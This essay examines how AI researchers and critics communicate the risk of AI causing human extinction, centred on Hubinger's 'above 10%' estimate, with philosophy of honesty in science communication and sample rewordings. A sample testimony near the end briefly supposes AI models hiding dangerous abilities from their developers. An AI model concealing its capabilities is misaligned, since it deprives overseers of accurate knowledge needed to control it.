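Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the computer maker Oxide, objects to the fear itself. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he recalls causing an unjustified panic among less technical people when he was young. He learned that the public trusts experts because of their expertise, so experts have to be careful about what they claim, especially when they raise an alarm. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would happen. Cantrill notes that Coxon is not an expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction, and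 on a podcast Cantrill asked for a biologist to comment.

Harford asks what these forecasts are for. Some predictions are small talk, and others win attention or a reputation. He retells a story in which King Louis XI of France planned to execute an astrologer and asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by replying that he would die three days before the king.

Even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10% would still need to know how extinction might happen and what would prevent it.

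These objections apply to some parts of Hubinger's post much more than others. Besides giving his 10% estimate, he admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one, a phrase Newport quotes.

Gold's and Cantrill's criticisms are strong against the 10% estimate. They do little to weaken the statement about the missing plan, because Hubinger leads the team that would be expected to know whether one exists. That statement is also the most useful one for a government, which could ask Anthropic what a plan would have to contain and why the company is going ahead without one. Most of the public argument was nevertheless about the 10% estimate.

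### Lying, misleading and leaving things out

Nobody has shown that Hubinger, Harris or Raskin lied, that is, said something they believed to be false. But a person can also mislead by saying something true that leads listeners to a false conclusion. John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, argues that the difference between lying and misleading matters little when scientists address the public, because lay people often can't tell what an expert has said from what the expert has implied. He gives the example of the seismologists who discussed the risk before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. He writes that they could have acted irresponsibly even if their statements were literally true.

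John calls scientific deceit "wishful speaking". Scientists do this when they make a claim that their field's standards don't support because people believing it would have benefits, whether or not it is true. Believing the claim themselves doesn't excuse them. John imagines a climate scientist who honestly believes that warming will be worse than feared, but whose evidence nobody has reviewed yet. If her field requires reviewed evidence, she is wrong to make the claim as a scientist, even if it turns out to be true.

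By this test, no alignment scientist can properly announce, as a scientist, that the chance of extinction is above 10%, because the field has no accepted way to establish such a number. By saying "I personally think", Hubinger reports his own opinion, on which he is the best authority. But people listened because of his job, and John holds experts responsible for what they imply. The number is therefore open to criticism, but it would be wishful speaking only if Hubinger gave it without caring whether it was true, and there is no sign of that.

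The plane story comes closer to dishonesty. The people who tell it presumably chose the image for its effect, and it implies, without support, that engineers have found a fault in a particular machine. Harris and Raskin do seem to believe in the danger, so it is probably fairer to call the story careless than deceitful.

John thinks silence can also deceive, when people expect experts to speak up and take their silence to mean that some claim is well established. He also describes an epidemiologist who tells the public one day that a study of a vaccine found no side effects, the next day that another study found none, and on the third day that no known mechanism would cause any. Each statement is true, but she never mentions the animal studies that did find side effects.

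An AI company could mislead people in the same way by saying that its current models are low risk, that it tests them all and that it has a large safety team, while leaving out that it has no plan for superintelligence. A campaigner could mislead them by quoting Hubinger, Hinton and Yampolskiy without ever mentioning the superforecasters.

Someone could still defend the plane story as a useful simplification. John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open or honest. According to Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, John reasons that honesty should be the default, but that the public may treat an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence, so a falsely precise claim can sometimes lead people to a true belief when a careful one would not.

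This defence only works if the speaker knows which belief is true. Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, but the two sides of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk ended with estimates more than a factor of 150 apart, so nobody knows how much alarm a simplification should produce. Figdor also objects that scientists compete for the public's trust with companies, campaigners and the media. She thinks honesty matters most for institutions that can't take that trust for granted, and AI laboratories surely can't. Honesty may not lose them much trust anyway. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) support this in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

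### What does a false alarm cost?

Researchers have to decide how sure they should be before they raise an alarm. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, considers a similar problem in laboratory tests of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Toxicologists compare cancer rates in dosed and undosed animals. The stronger the evidence of a difference they require, the fewer false alarms they will raise, but the more real dangers they will miss. They can't reduce both errors without a better test, so they have to weigh the harm each would do. Douglas argues that scientists can't leave this judgment to others, because the public treats their statements as authoritative.

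Her argument can be written as a formula. Suppose a warning leads to precautions that cause a loss of F if the danger isn't real, and silence causes a loss of L if it is, because the precautions would have prevented it. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a warning is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above F/(F + L). If L is 99 times as large as F, the threshold is 1%.

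So a researcher doesn't need to believe in a 10% chance of extinction to be justified in speaking. But almost any probability passes the test when the loss is as large as extinction, which is the same problem as in Pascal's wager. False alarms also do harm. Wright quotes a June 2026 article in which Newport accused Silicon Valley of "doom trolling" and wrote that the harm to public mental health had arguably outweighed the benefits of AI so far.

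A researcher can consider the harm an error could cause when deciding whether to speak, but not when estimating the probability of extinction. Douglas accepts that values have no direct place in an argument about what is true. A researcher who believes the chance is 3% may be right to warn everyone she can reach, but she can't say it is 10% to make them listen.

### Who gains from fear?

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people took it for marketing. Wright thinks this is almost certainly partly true. A company could benefit from appearing to build an unstoppable, almost alien technology that only it can keep safe, though it wouldn't want to scare its customers into a boycott. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that he and his colleagues really were scared and that "it's not galaxy brained marketing". Wright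 and Thomas could both be right, since a company can profit from an employee's sincere fear.

Companies also profit when people feel safe, and the best-known cases of commercial deceit about danger involved false reassurance. John cites the tobacco industry's efforts to keep the public from accepting that smoking causes cancer, and a comparison of 96 studies of sertraline, an antidepressant made by Pfizer. All 55 studies that Pfizer funded and controlled reported positive results, while results from the other 41 were far more mixed. An AI company that wants investors and light regulation has similar reasons to play down the risk of extinction.

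The critics have interests too. Gold builds AI infrastructure for a living, and Cantrill's company sells computers. *If Anyone Builds It* promotes a book. Journalists and newsletter writers on every side gain readers from the argument, because "fear sells", as the AI newsletter Interconnects put it.

According to John, a selfish motive doesn't make a claim deceitful if the evidence supports it. When we know a speaker has something to gain, we have reason to ask for the evidence, but neither those who put the risk of AI extinction at 10% nor those who put it at 0.1% have much.

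### Four other ways to say it

Valentine suggests four wordings for a researcher who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and admits that each has a cost:

- **Explain first.** The researcher says that there are no good models and that experts disagree about basic assumptions, then gives 20% as the answer she would give if forced. This is accurate, but it usually gets lost when someone quotes her.
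- **Use words.** She says there is "a small but serious chance". Her estimate disappears.
- **Quote a survey.** She gives the median answer of AI researchers and the spread around it. This is factually correct, but it isn't her own view.
- **Decline.** She refuses to give a number because the uncertainty is too deep, but says that the risk is "way, way too high". Valentine thinks this conveys hardly anything.

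Quoting a survey can also mislead listeners about the speaker's own views. If Hubinger answered a question about his views with the survey's 5%, listeners would probably conclude that he was about half as worried as he is.

The first wording is the best of the four if people quote it accurately. Two writers misreported even Hubinger's short sentence. Wright quoted parts of it but dropped "I personally think", and wrote that Hubinger had "confidently declared" the likelihood. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence correctly but then described it as a prediction for 2030, although Hubinger had given a decade. Speakers can make such errors less likely by putting the qualification in the same clause as the number. A reporter can easily cut a separate sentence about uncertainty, but it is harder to remove the first four words from "my guess, without data,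 is above 10%".

### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because they often judge the likelihood of events whose frequency can't be measured. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the standard for analysts in American intelligence agencies, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts should also explain what makes them uncertain and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their level of uncertainty.

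The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding by the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. When it gives a likelihood for a finding, that normally implies high confidence unless it says otherwise. Under that convention, the panel would probably not give a likelihood for AI extinction.

Hubinger could have written that he put the likelihood above 10% and had low confidence in that figure. This would tell readers much of what Lohn's calculations of Belief and Plausibility are meant to show, without any arithmetic. But people might take "low confidence" to mean "probably not", when it means the estimate could be far too high or far too low. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that senior officials were confused when intelligence assessments put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, so a speaker should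 state them in separate sentences and explain the one about confidence.

A range can also show uncertainty, but the evidence on ranges is mixed. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* describes studies in which giving a range for a health risk reduced understanding, made the risk seem larger or made the source less credible. It also notes that a wide range can be enough for a decision. A patient who hears that a drug has a 10–70% chance of relieving chronic pain may be quite sure she wants it. Likewise, a citizen may want AI companies to demonstrate safety whether the chance of extinction is 0.5% or 20%.

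Dhami reports that Canadian analysts avoided numbers because they found them hard to calculate, feared they would seem falsely precise, and worried that managers would use them to grade the analysts' performance. People who forecast extinction face the first two problems but not the third.

### One warning in three versions

The following versions adapt Hubinger's post. They are illustrations, and he did not write them. Each one names the outcome, the period, whose estimate it is, how far others disagree and what the estimate rests on. A headline has room for about 20 words:

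> Anthropic researcher guesses AI has over 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036; many forecasters guess under 1%

The word "guesses" makes clear what the number is based on. The second half is defensible because the median superforecaster put the risk below 1% even for the whole period to 2100.

An interview leaves room for what the speaker knows from his work:

> I guess there's more than a one-in-ten chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years, though nobody can calculate this. Plenty of careful people think it's less than one in a hundred. I do know from my job that we don't yet have a plan for controlling an AI far more capable than we are.

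Legislators need more, because they may act on the answer and can ask questions about it:

> I think there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill every human being in the ten years to September 2036 if companies go on developing it as they do now. This is my personal judgement, and I have low confidence in it. The figure could be much too high or much too low, because there are no past cases to count and experts have no agreed model of how extinction would happen. Others put the risk lower. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. I would lower my estimate if someone showed that a method for controlling today's systems also works on much more capable ones. I would raise it if we found that our models were hiding dangerous abilities from us.

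The condition about companies is not in Hubinger's post, and a real witness would have to decide whether his number depends on it. The witness also has to say how large the disagreement is. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody has a crystal ball and that researchers disagree about scenarios ranging from fantastically good to terrible, according to openparliament.ca. That is honest, but legislators couldn't tell whether he gave the terrible scenarios a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

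### Comparisons that still work

Speakers who want an analogy can still use the plane if they make it an untried design. Suppose a company has designed a new type of aircraft, far more powerful than any before it, and plans to put everyone in the world aboard. No authority has certified it, and nobody has worked out which tests it would have to pass. Some of the designers fear it will crash, while others think a crash is very unlikely.

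This version keeps the three things the original got right and leaves out the crash rate. It also leads to the sensible demand that the company test the aircraft before anyone boards. Its main weakness is that aviation authorities know how to certify planes, so listeners may assume that a similar procedure already exists for AI. It would also mislead people about existing AI models, which Hubinger considers low risk.

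The analogy of a doctor reading an unfamiliar scan is better for explaining low confidence, because the doctor can have good reason to be frightened and still be unable to give reliable odds. It is a poor guide to policy, though, because the shadow on the scan is there whatever the doctor does, whereas companies can decide not to build a superintelligence.

Comparisons with an airliner's crash rate only suit things that someone has counted, such as how often a particular model fails a particular test. This also applies to reassuring comparisons, such as those in the Reactor Safety Study's summary, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later disowned. An AI company that called superintelligence "safer than flying" would have no better support for that claim than Raskin had for his plane comparison.
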